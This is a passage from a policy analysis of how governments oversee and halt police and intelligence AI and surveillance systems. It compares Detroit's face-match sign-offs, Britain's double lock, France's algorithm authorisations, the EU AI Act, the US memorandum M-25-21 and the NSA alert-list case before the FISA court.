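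3. If the examiner finds a likely match, a second examiner and a supervisor must agree with it. All three sign.
4. The detective looks for independent evidence. A face match together with a witness's choice from a lineup does not justify an arrest.
5. Before making an arrest or asking for a warrant, the detective obtains written approval from his own commanding officer and from the commanding officer of Investigative Operations.

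The two examiners and their supervisor compare the same pair of photographs, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. The commanders add more protection against error because they have to ask what the detective has found apart from the match.

Detroit's rules do more to shield witnesses from outside influence than to shield the second examiner. The officer who presents a photo lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that facial recognition was used. The rules do not require the department to hide the first examiner's conclusion from the second, though it could easily do so by giving the second examiner several candidates and asking which, if any, matches.

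The procedures for searches and arrests include no emergency exception to the signature requirements. If an examiner or the supervisor refuses to sign, the detective gets no lead from that search. If a commander refuses, the detective can't make the arrest or request the warrant. The procedures don't name anyone who can overrule a refusal, but they also don't require anyone to delete a rejected match. An officer who breaks the rules commits major misconduct, and the stated remedy is dismissal.

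Earlier restrictions had failed to prevent wrongful arrests. Williams's was one of three known wrongful arrests in which Detroit police relied on the technology, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*, and all three people were Black. Metro Times reported that police made the other two arrests under newer policies that already treated a match as only a tip. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the settlement's policies "best-in-the-nation" but still objects to any police use of the technology. The settlement mainly adds a named person who must refuse when the independent evidence is missing.

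The department may not propose reducing the number of supervisors who must approve an arrest for four years, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan can enforce that promise until June 2028. After that, the department could ask the city's Board of Police Commissioners to relax the rules. The board receives weekly counts of searches, leads and searches that produced no lead. The required counts do not include how often a second examiner disagreed or a commander refused an arrest, which would show whether the extra approvals change any decisions.

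### Britain's double lock

Britain's best-known two-key design is the "double lock" in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which controls access to private communications and data. A minister decides to issue a warrant for an intrusive power, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve it before it takes effect. For police warrants to hack phones or computers, a police chief takes the minister's place.

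Under the double lock, a minister and a judge review a proposed intrusion, not the software used to carry it out. The judge can deprive a lead-generating system of data by refusing a warrant for a bulk dataset, but approving the warrant does not certify the algorithm that will search the data. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), the watchdog these judges belong to, deals with AI mainly through inspections. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a new framework for identifying AI that falls within IPCO's remit, including tools that agencies use to support their warrant applications. Mistakes by such a tool could undermine the double lock, because the minister and the judge would both read the same flawed application.

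In an emergency the minister or police chief can issue a warrant alone, and the judge must decide by the end of the third working day afterwards. In 2024 agencies obtained 3,028 authorisations for targeted hacking, of which 565 (19%) were urgent, and 3,058 for targeted interception, of which 264 (9%) were urgent.

If the judge then refuses, the warrant ends and the agency must stop the activity as soon as it reasonably can. The judge may also order the agency to destroy what it collected, or restrict how it uses the material. But its analysts may already have learned something from an intercepted call over two or three days, and no order can undo that.

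A minister who disagrees with a refusal can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the head of the watchdog, to review the decision. The minister cannot overrule the judge, and if the commissioner also refuses, the Act provides no further appeal.

Judges still depend on departments for information. In 2023 the foreign secretary denied the commissioner access to some documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. IPCO obtained them only in September 2024. The dispute concerned oversight documents, not a particular warrant, but it shows that even a watchdog with strong legal powers can wait a long time for information.

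### France's two authorisations

France requires approval for the algorithm as well as for the identification of anyone it flags. Its intelligence services may ask to use software that searches telecommunications connection data (records of who contacted whom, and when) for faint signs of a threat. In *Avis sur le projet de loi actualisant la programmation militaire*, written for the upper house's law committee, Senator Jourda (2026) counted eight such algorithms since 2017, six of which were still running in May 2026.

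A statute of 16 August, *Loi n° 2026-791 programmation militaire* (2026), rewrote the governing rule, article L. 851-3 of the internal security code. The article permits the use of algorithms against terrorism, foreign interference, threats to national defence and some serious organised crime. From 1 July 2029 it will permit them only against terrorism, unless Parliament changes the law again.

The first authorisation lets the algorithm run. The prime minister grants it after hearing from the CNCTR, an independent commission that reviews surveillance requests. The commission has 45 days to give its opinion if the algorithm uses full web addresses, which can reveal what someone was reading; the bill gave it 30 days in other cases. The opinion does not bind the prime minister, but an unfavourable one sends the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The court, not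 the government, then decides whether to uphold the commission's objection, and has 24 hours to rule under the *Code de la sécurité intérieure*.

Until this year, the prime minister could proceed if the commission missed its deadline, because the law treated its silence as an opinion. For first requests, the new statute bars anyone from running the algorithm until the court has ruled. Jourda explained that renewals still follow the general rule, under which the commission's silence counts as an opinion and the prime minister can proceed.

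Once the prime minister has approved the algorithm an intelligence service requested, a separate unit under the prime minister, the Groupement interministériel de contrôle, runs it. The unit immediately destroys data that the algorithm does not flag. The service cannot see the data that passes through the algorithm or learn who is behind an alert.

The service needs a second authorisation to identify the person concerned. The prime minister or a delegate must grant it, again after hearing from the commission. The service then has 60 days to use the data, after which it must delete them. According to Jourda, the second authorisation is mainly meant to control the number of alerts and prevent a malfunctioning algorithm from exposing large numbers of people. If an algorithm suddenly flagged 50,000 phones, the service would have 50,000 anonymous alerts and no names.

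The government may not use the urgent procedure to start or renew an algorithm, but the *Loi n° 2026-791 programmation militaire* does not extend that ban to identifying a flagged person. In a justified emergency, the prime minister can apparently order an identification at once, over the commission's objection and before the court rules. If the court then finds the operation unlawful, it can annul the authorisation and order the data destroyed. This division is reasonable, because an algorithm takes about 18 months to design and can hardly be needed overnight, whereas an alert about an imminent attack might need a response within a day. However, it also makes the safeguard weakest when a person loses anonymity.

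The first authorisation lasts two months and renewals last four. Each renewal request must include the number of alerts the algorithm produced and an analysis of how relevant they were. The commission therefore has regular opportunities to object to a poor system, and evidence to support its objections. France's parliamentary intelligence committee has said that not all the algorithms had produced the hoped-for results, but that it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

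Legislators disagreed about how to review changes to an approved algorithm. The National Assembly wanted any significant change to trigger the same full review as a new algorithm. The Senate's law committee voted against this because operators often update details such as lists of phone numbers, and a 45-day wait could make a tool against cyberattacks useless. It proposed giving the commission seven days for each renewal instead of the bill's 72 hours, and the final law adopted this change. The Senate's concern is justified for small updates, but someone has to decide which updates are small, and the commission's president told Jourda that the commission was already at the limit of its capacity.

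In practice the commission also takes part in designing the algorithms it later reviews. This should help its members understand what they are approving, but it may also make them slower to notice flaws in a design they helped shape, which would make their mistakes more correlated with the designers'.

### Permission for live face recognition

The AI Act requires European police to get separate permission before using live facial recognition in public. Article 5 generally bans the practice, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* lists four conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply. The system must perform remote biometric identification, work in real time, operate in a publicly accessible space and serve law enforcement. The ban therefore does not cover a search of last week's recorded footage, although other duties in the Act may apply.

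The exceptions cover searches for missing people and certain crime victims, threats to life or of a terrorist attack, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law that allows these uses. Each use then needs express authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding, according to the Act's explanatory note in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35*. If Mr Hale had walked past the camera van in an EU country, the police would have needed that authorisation before switching on the cameras, and two officers would have had to confirm his match unless national law exempted them.

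Police can start without permission only if the situation makes it impossible to get it first, and they must apply within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all the data, results and outputs. The Act gives them no power to overrule the refusal. The deletion requirement is stricter than the British rule, under which a judge decides whether the agency has to destroy anything. The urgency exception still needs to stay narrow, because deletion cannot undo a search or an arrest that officers made in the first few hours.

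### What a low refusal rate means

British judges rarely refuse applications. In 2024 they refused 13 of the roughly 7,200 that required their decision, or about 0.18%. Eight of the 13 were among 3,036 applications for targeted hacking, and only one was among 3,059 for targeted interception. Three were requests to keep legally privileged material, such as a lawyer's advice, and one concerned a class of bulk personal datasets. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) likewise described the small number of refusals as consistent with previous years.

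The watchdog attributes this to careful applicants, who in its view show a consistently high understanding of the law. A sceptic would reply that judges defer to ministers on national security, and could point to the Act's instruction that they apply the principles of judicial review, which traditionally leave a minister some room for judgment. (The Act also tells them to take enough care to protect privacy, so their task is not purely formal.)

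The refusal rate cannot settle the argument, because it is the share of applications that are unjustified multiplied by the share of those that judges catch. Judges would refuse 0.18% of applications if 0.2% were unjustified and they caught 90% of those, but also if 2% were unjustified and they caught only 9%. The safeguard would be excellent in the first case and very poor in the second.

The number of refusals also excludes cases that judges send back. In 2024, judges sought clarification in 93 cases, and in most of them the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request enough for the judge to approve it. Even if none of these cases overlap with the refusals, the two groups together show that judges visibly questioned only about 1.5% of applications.

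A single official at IPCO decides most requests for communications data, such as phone records, without a minister. In 2024 these officials made 320,539 decisions, rejecting 65 requests and returning 29,129, or 9%, for more work. They therefore questioned requests about six times as often as the judges did, although they almost never refused one outright. Warrant applications may be better by the time they reach a judge, since departmental lawyers and a minister have already examined them, or judges may find it harder to question a decision that a minister has already made. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

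Judges sometimes refuse a whole type of request. In 2019 they turned down a number of police applications for "thematic" hacking warrants, which can cover a group of people or devices, and asked forces for more information about others. This is some evidence that judges don't approve everything they receive, but it is little evidence of how well they assess the facts of an individual case.

A better test would be to have a second judge review a sample of old applications without knowing the outcome. If the two judges often disagreed, some of the original approvals would deserve another look. Even if they nearly always agreed, both could have made the same mistakes, so the sample should include some applications later found to rest on false information.

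## Rules that require a non-compliant system to be switched off

A comply-or-discontinue rule sets safeguards and a deadline. After the deadline, an agency must switch off any covered system that lacks the safeguards, without anyone having to prove that the system makes mistakes. Officials who want to keep a system running have to show that they tested it. A two-key design, by contrast, stops a system only if somebody refuses to agree.

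The main American example is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. It gave federal agencies 365 days to adopt seven safeguards for high-impact AI or "safely discontinue" any use that lacked them. It replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), a 2024 memorandum in which the Biden administration had set a similar deadline of 1 December 2024.

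### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is high-impact under M-25-21 when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, privacy, health or safety. The budget office presumes that certain uses meet this test. In law enforcement, these include face matching, crime forecasts, risk scores for individuals, social media monitoring and the tracking of private vehicles over time in public places. Nearly all the police systems described so far would be on that list if a federal agency ran them.

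An agency can rebut the presumption by arguing that its officers do not mainly rely on the output. Having a human make the decision is not enough, because under OMB's rules a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But the term "principal basis" gives agencies room to argue when software only generates leads. Police rules usually treat a face match as a tip, and an agency can cite its own rule as proof that no decision rests mainly on the match.

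Officers may act differently in practice, as Hausman found when ICE changed its detention software. An agency could test its claim similarly, by comparing officers' decisions with and without the output. M-25-21 does not require that comparison, so the agency can base the classification on a description of how officers are supposed to work.

### The seven safeguards and the duty to stop

An agency with a high-impact system must test it before deployment, write an impact assessment, monitor the results and train the operators. It must provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. It must also give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when appropriate, and take feedback from users and the public.

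The impact assessment does the most to establish who is responsible, because someone inside the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Appeals are a much weaker safeguard in intelligence and law enforcement, since Mr Hale could hardly appeal against a face match if nobody told him it had led to his being stopped.

M-25-21 gives agencies little guidance on how to stop, and OMB does not define "safely". The duty applies to the AI function, so an agency could switch off face matching inside a case-management program and keep the rest. Presumably officers need another way to do the work and someone has to handle cases already under way, but the memorandum does not direct agencies to re-examine old alerts or delete data. An agency may restart the function once it complies, so most of these stops are suspensions. It must give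 up the use altogether only if it cannot properly reduce the risk.

The budget office can demand reports and hold accountability reviews, but it set no penalty for an agency that keeps using a non-compliant system. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by such a system would probably need another law to sue the agency.

### What happened on 3 April 2026

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes the replies and AI inventories of 28 agencies that its reporters contacted around the deadline. Most agencies must update these public lists of their AI uses every year. The table shows the most informative results.

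| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short, and listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot, and gave no information about appeals for its other two high-impact uses |
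| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, though an independent review was unfinished |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system, while its one deployed high-impact use still missed some requirements |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update |

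The deadline evidently had some effect, although agencies may have planned some of these retirements anyway. The NASA and State entries show that an agency can fail to put a safeguard in place, disclose the gap and keep the system. The two departments that do most federal police work had published nothing.

Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, rejected that as an excuse because agencies had known the deadline for a year. They had also known about similar safeguards since March 2024.

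The Justice Department's inventory, published early in 2026, listed 315 AI uses, 114 of which the department had deemed high-impact, according to FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows*. One of the department's tools predicts misconduct by newly admitted federal prisoners and assigns their security level accordingly. The FBI had nine high-impact uses, all deployed in law enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows* reported that the bureau had not completed the required steps for any of them as the deadline approached. The bureau had also started about five projects that use suggested face matches and other data to produce investigative leads, and four were already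 in operation.

There is no public report of a later update from the department. Outsiders can't tell whether the FBI finished the work without publishing it, switched the systems off, or carried on in breach of the memorandum.

A missed deadline is sometimes defensible, because an abrupt stop can do harm. If a tip-line tool has become the only means of sorting urgent calls, for example, the agency needs time to return staff to that work. In such cases, M-24-10 let an agency ask the budget office for one extension of up to a year, with a detailed justification, an account of its interim precautions and a plan for compliance. M-25-21 has no extension procedure, so an agency that needs more time must obtain a waiver or break the rule.

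### Homeland Security's late inventory

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent, posted its updated AI inventory in July, about three months late. The department has more than 50 high-impact uses in various stages of deployment, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology asked what had happened between April and July with the uses for which the department had earlier given no information about safeguards. If the safeguards did not exist in April, the department should have switched those systems off.

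ICE retired one system, the Hurricane Score, which predicted how likely immigrants in Alternatives to Detention, a programme that supervises them outside detention, were to miss their check-ins. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, reported that officers could take the score into account in their decisions. The "retired" label does not establish that the deadline caused the retirement, that ICE deleted the scores, or that anyone reconsidered the decisions officers had made with their help.

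ICE also moved a number-plate tool back to "pilot". Pilots are exempt from the seven safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum sets no maximum scale or duration. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the safeguards where practicable. The exemption makes sense, because an agency can only learn how often a plate reader errs on real roads by trying one there. A two-month trial at a few junctions would qualify. But relabelling a tool that officers already use in their daily work does not make it a trial, so ICE's move was legitimate only if the agency also cut the number of users or cameras and set an end date. Those limits matter all the more because drivers can hardly opt out of a plate reader.

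Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the department's border agency, reclassified an identity tool called Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity from high-impact to "presumed high-impact but determined not". It gave no reason and erased the safeguard entries it had previously filled in. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary and justification for each such decision, as far as law and government policy allow. Unless law or policy prevented publication, CBP seems to have broken that rule.

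The department did give a reason for downgrading the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications. It described the tool as an advanced search function whose output is not a principal basis for any decision. That could be true of ordinary searches, but it is less obvious for the face recognition used to detect fraud, since an officer might well refuse an application based on a match. Because the department stated its reason, outsiders can dispute it, and an auditor could count how many refusals followed a match.

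Reclassification is legitimate when the first label was wrong. The Department of Energy's Copilot tools are general office software, and treating every such assistant like a face-matching system would waste effort that riskier systems need. Reclassification can also move a system into the stricter category, as it did in July for one screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration. Guidance can lower the label for many agencies at once. According to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026), the Office of Personnel Management advised in August that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category, although M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses presumed to be high-impact.

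The 2025 memorandum made two of these routes easier than they had been.

| Way to keep a system without all the safeguards | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reclassify it | The chief AI officer decides in person, on a documented risk assessment, and tells the budget office within 30 days | An "appropriate agency official" notifies the chief AI officer in writing, and the budget office sees the decision on request |
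| Call it a pilot | No general exemption, only narrow ones for testing and for judging a possible purchase | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Waive a safeguard | The chief AI officer decides in person and tells the budget office within 30 days | The same |
| Take more time | One extension of up to a year | No procedure |

Reviewers have disagreed about the quality of Homeland Security's reporting. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded in October that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards.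 GAO checked for required fields two months before the safeguards were due. An inventory can contain those fields and still reveal very little about how well an enforcement tool performs, which anyone would need to know before ordering it switched off.

### Waivers

A waiver is the most transparent way to avoid switching off a non-compliant system. The chief AI officer may excuse a particular system from a safeguard after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to the budget office, and publish a summary and justification where the law allows. For example, if a supplier updates a search tool during a kidnapping case and the earlier tests no longer describe it, it would be reasonable to waive retesting until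 the case is over.

Agencies rarely use waivers. The one active waiver that FedScoop described in April covered a document-search tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need a waiver. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a system achieves the same result with less paperwork, though some agencies may have met the requirements.

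Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a much broader power. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a revised directive, in effect since September 2026, lets the officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that these waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, thinks any competent chief AI officer could argue around that condition.

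Her objection is stronger for the department's own bans than for the safeguards in M-25-21. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so waiving its safeguards should still require a written risk assessment, a report to the budget office and yearly renewal. The department's own bans are not backed by government-wide policy. For example, M-25-21 has no equivalent to the department's ban on improper large-scale monitoring or tracking of individuals, so the chief AI officer could lift that ban without contradicting the budget office.

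The ban is already relevant to a $125 million contract that ICE awarded to Thomson Reuters Special Services in September. The services would allow the agency to monitor a million people. ICE told Wilkinson that it would check any AI used under the contract against the directive. She reports no waiver for it.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is the hardest test of the rule so far. ICE and CBP officers use this phone app to photograph a person's face or scan fingerprints without contact, and to search federal records for a match. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* reported that both agencies began using it in May 2025. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reported officials' statements that officers had used it more than 100,000 times and that it had reduced detentions of people with legal status.

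The department classes the app as high-impact. In the description that La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes* gave in June 2026, the department was still analysing its full effects. The rule requires an impact assessment before deployment, and required proof of it by 3 April. If the analysis really was unfinished in June, ICE should have switched the app off or obtained a waiver, and there is no public report that it did either. (The description may have been out of date by then, and the department could have completed the work before its July update.)

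According to the same description, the app's results are neither the sole nor the principal basis for enforcement. If so, Mobile Fortify doesn't meet the definition of high-impact AI, and the department could downgrade it using the same argument it made for the consular database. But Hendrix notes that ICE has also called the results a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and that the news site 404 Media documented a raid in which the app misidentified the same woman twice. An officer who treats a result as definitive is making it the principal basis for any action that follows, so the department seems right to have kept the high-impact label.

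The app seems to be spreading. A September 2025 privacy document sets out a plan to give a face-matching app "believed to be" Mobile Fortify to local police who work under agreements that let them enforce immigration law under ICE's supervision (Biometric Update, *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*). The plan could potentially cover more than a thousand agencies (Cox 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police had access by June (Anderson 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*).

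Under the plan, an officer who submits a photograph would receive a text message that either tells him not to detain the person under ICE's authority or gives him a reference code for getting more information from ICE. He would have less information than the officer in Mr Hale's camera van, who could compare two faces, so he could hardly override a wrong match on his own judgment.

Switching off Mobile Fortify would involve two agencies. ICE can withdraw the app from its own officers, but it does not own the matching software, which runs on CBP's systems. The same systems check travellers at airports and borders, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Because the duty to discontinue applies to a function rather than the whole system, CBP could in principle refuse searches from the street and keep the airport checks running. A bill proposed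 by Democrats in Congress on 15 January 2026 would make roughly that division by confining such apps to ports of entry, according to Dnews' *Πώς η ICE συλλαμβάνει κόσμο με αναγνώριση προσώπου στο κινητό*. A lawsuit in Illinois also challenges the app.

### Intelligence and national-security systems

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. It also exempts the intelligence agencies, including the FBI's intelligence elements, from the seven safeguards, though OMB encourages them to adopt the safeguards. A face-matching tool used by the FBI's criminal investigators could therefore have to meet the deadline, while a similar tool used by its intelligence staff would not.

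Secrecy is the obvious reason for the exemption, and it justifies part of it, because a foreign service could learn from a public inventory which messages an agency can search. But an agency can test a system, record its errors and switch it off without publishing anything, so secrecy is a poor reason to drop these safeguards.

The Biden administration tried to fill the gap in October 2024 with its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*. The framework set safeguards and banned some uses of AI, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights. The Trump administration soon stopped relying on it. In April 2025, OMB's examples of policies that apply to national security systems included the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI, the intelligence community's ethics principles and the directive on autonomous weapons,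 but not the framework.

The framework appears to have lost force on 5 June 2026, when President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced the order it accompanied. He ordered a new governance policy in its place, due by about 3 September. Unless that policy becomes public, outsiders will not know whether it keeps the duty to discontinue from M-25-21, and so whether an American intelligence agency has to switch off a system it has never tested.

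### Europe's duty to suspend

The EU's AI Act treats the ability to stop a system and the duty to stop it separately. Article 14(4) requires the supplier of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse an output, and can bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or similar procedure. This applies to many police uses, including face matching and some risk scores. The requirement does not itself oblige anyone to stop a system.

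Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a police force or other organisation that uses a high-risk system to monitor it and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to consider that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used according to its instructions, it must suspend its use and, without undue delay, inform the supplier and the public authority that supervises such systems.

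The American duty begins with a missing safeguard and the European one with a suspected danger, so they catch different failures. Suppose a force has never tested its cameras and has heard no complaints. Under the American rule it would have to switch them off on the deadline, whereas Article 26 might give it no reason to act. Now suppose that the force has complete paperwork, and a new study finds that the cameras misidentify one ethnic group far more often than others. Article 26 would probably require an immediate suspension. M-25-21 would let the agency try to reduce the problem first, and would require it to stop only if it could not. (The European rule is less lax about untested systems than this suggests, because the supplier must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.)

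European suppliers can also argue that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so suppliers cannot exempt personal risk scores this way, whereas American agencies still can.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. The word "exclusively" makes this exclusion narrower in one respect than the American exemption for whole agencies. If a security service lends its face-matching tool to detectives investigating ordinary crime, the Act covers that use. In practice, someone outside the service would have to find out about the loan before the Act could be enforced.

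These high-risk duties do not bind police yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay also covers the two-person check on face matches, but not the ban on live face recognition, which already applies. For high-risk systems already in use, the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Until the duties apply, any requirement for a European police force to stop using software it doubts must come from data-protection law, national rules or its own chief.

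## Courts and watchdogs that can order a stop

A duty to switch off a system is weak if the agency decides whether it has complied. Courts and some regulators can overrule that decision. A court can forbid a search or strike down the law behind it, and a data-protection regulator can order a police force to change how it uses personal records or stop using them. Inspectors general, advisory boards and many parliamentary committees can only report and recommend a stop.

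Courts and watchdogs both depend on what the agency tells them. If an agency misdescribes a secret system to a judge, the judge will approve the system as described while the real one does something else. This happened for more than two years at an American surveillance court. The government later declassified the court's orders and its own admissions, so outsiders can follow the case almost day by day.

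### The NSA's alert list

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect American phone records in bulk. The records showed the phone numbers, time and length of each call, but not names or what was said. They apparently covered virtually all domestic calls, according to *In re Application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an Order*, a case summary in the University of Michigan's Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse database. Because nearly all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, the court allowed analysts to search them only with phone numbers for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist organisations.

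The NSA also generated leads with an "alert list" of phone numbers of interest to counterterrorism analysts. Every day, software compared the list with the incoming records and notified the analysts if a foreign number on it had been in contact with an American one. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11%) had met the court's standard, according to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009).

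The NSA did treat the two groups differently. A match on an approved number could start automatic "chaining", in which software traces a number's contacts. After a match on an unapproved number, an analyst first had to decide whether the number met the standard. NSA staff saw the daily comparison as a way to find numbers that deserved a closer look. They also thought the court's rule covered only "archived" data, by which the agency meant records already in the analysts' databases.

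Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where to store the records and when to archive them, so under its interpretation it could choose when the rule applied. The comparison was also a search in any ordinary sense, since it revealed that an American had been in touch with a number nobody had approved.

### How the NSA misdescribed the list

The court's authorisation expired about every 90 days, and the NSA had to report on its compliance each time it sought a renewal. In August 2006 it reported that the alert list held 3,980 numbers. It said that all the foreign numbers met the standard, and that the domestic ones either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met it. This description was false, and the agency repeated it in similar form until December 2008.

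The mistake began with a draft by a managing lawyer at the NSA, who asked colleagues to "make sure everything I have siad (sic) is absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The NSA later explained that its lawyers and intelligence staff had understood the same terms differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Walton did not rule on whether anyone had meant to mislead him. Intent made little difference to the court's ability to stop the system, because an honest mistake kept the court uninformed for as long as a lie would have.

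Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem at an NSA briefing on 9 January 2009. They asked the agency that day to confirm what they had heard, and told the court on 15 January. The NSA first tried to repair the software so that it would discard matches on unapproved numbers, but then loaded the wrong list. On 24 January it shut the whole process down, before any judge had ordered it to.

On 28 January the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) demanded to know who in the executive branch had been aware of the unapproved numbers, and raised the possibility of contempt proceedings. The Justice Department admitted the violations in February but argued that the court did not need to act further, given the NSA's repairs and a wider internal review.

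Walton had reasons to doubt the repairs. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts had used 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers to search the phone records, without realising which data they were searching. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. But two analysts used another 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009. On 26 February 2009, the government disclosed that a second automated tool had been making unapproved searches since May 2006.

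### The order of 2 March 2009

Judge Walton concluded that the NSA had broken the safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), he restricted access to the records but let the collection continue.

| Activity | Position after 2 March |
|---|---|
| Collecting new phone records | Continued |
| Checking the data and testing software repairs | Allowed for the staff who did that work |
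| Searching for intelligence | Only with the court's approval, case by case |
| Searching to counter an imminent threat to human life | Allowed at once, with written notice to the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day |
| Running the alert list | Already off |

Under the exception, the government could judge for itself whether a threat was imminent and search without waiting for a judge, but it still had to meet the same standard of suspicion. Its written notice to the court had to give the phone number, the facts behind the suspicion and the nature of the threat. An analyst with an urgent lead on a Friday night could search immediately, and the court would have the notice by Monday afternoon.

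Judge Walton let the collection continue because the government had repeatedly sworn that it was vital to national security. This was cautious, since the NSA could run a postponed search later but might never recover records it had failed to collect. But the agency also kept gathering the phone records of people under no suspicion, which he had authorised, when he no longer trusted it to follow his rules.

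Walton also questioned whether the programme was worth having. The NSA had cited 275 reports to the FBI, which named 2,549 phone numbers, and three preliminary investigations the FBI had opened as a result. Walton replied that opening a preliminary investigation did not seem "particularly significant" by itself. In a later sworn declaration, the NSA (2009) corrected the counts to 274 reports and 2,888 numbers.

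### How normal searches returned

To regain ordinary access, the government had to finish its review, disclose any further breaches, show that its technical repairs worked and propose new safeguards. The FBI's director also had to swear to the programme's value. This put the burden on the agency, so Walton did not have to find every remaining fault himself.

The Department of Justice's *Report of the United States* (2009), filed in August, disclosed more violations, including that analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could see search results from which the NSA had not removed protected information about Americans. The government also made a stronger case for the programme than it had in February, reporting 27 full FBI investigations that rested at least partly on the programme's tips. These investigations are good evidence that the FBI used the tips, but they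 do not establish how many attacks the tips helped to prevent.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501* recounts that the court ended case-by-case approval on 3 September 2009, six months after Walton's order. The alert list did not return with the other searches. The government had asked to resume only "non-automated" queries, and in August it reported that the list was still off.

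Less than three weeks later, the NSA told the court about new breaches, in which analysts had passed search results to colleagues who lacked the required training. Walton was "deeply troubled" and summoned officials to a hearing on 28 September. A month later the court ruled that analysts could share results with other trained staff. The court reasonably left ordinary access in place, because the new breaches were much less serious than years of unapproved searches. But the breaches show that a court can learn little from an agency's sworn report that it has fixed its problems.

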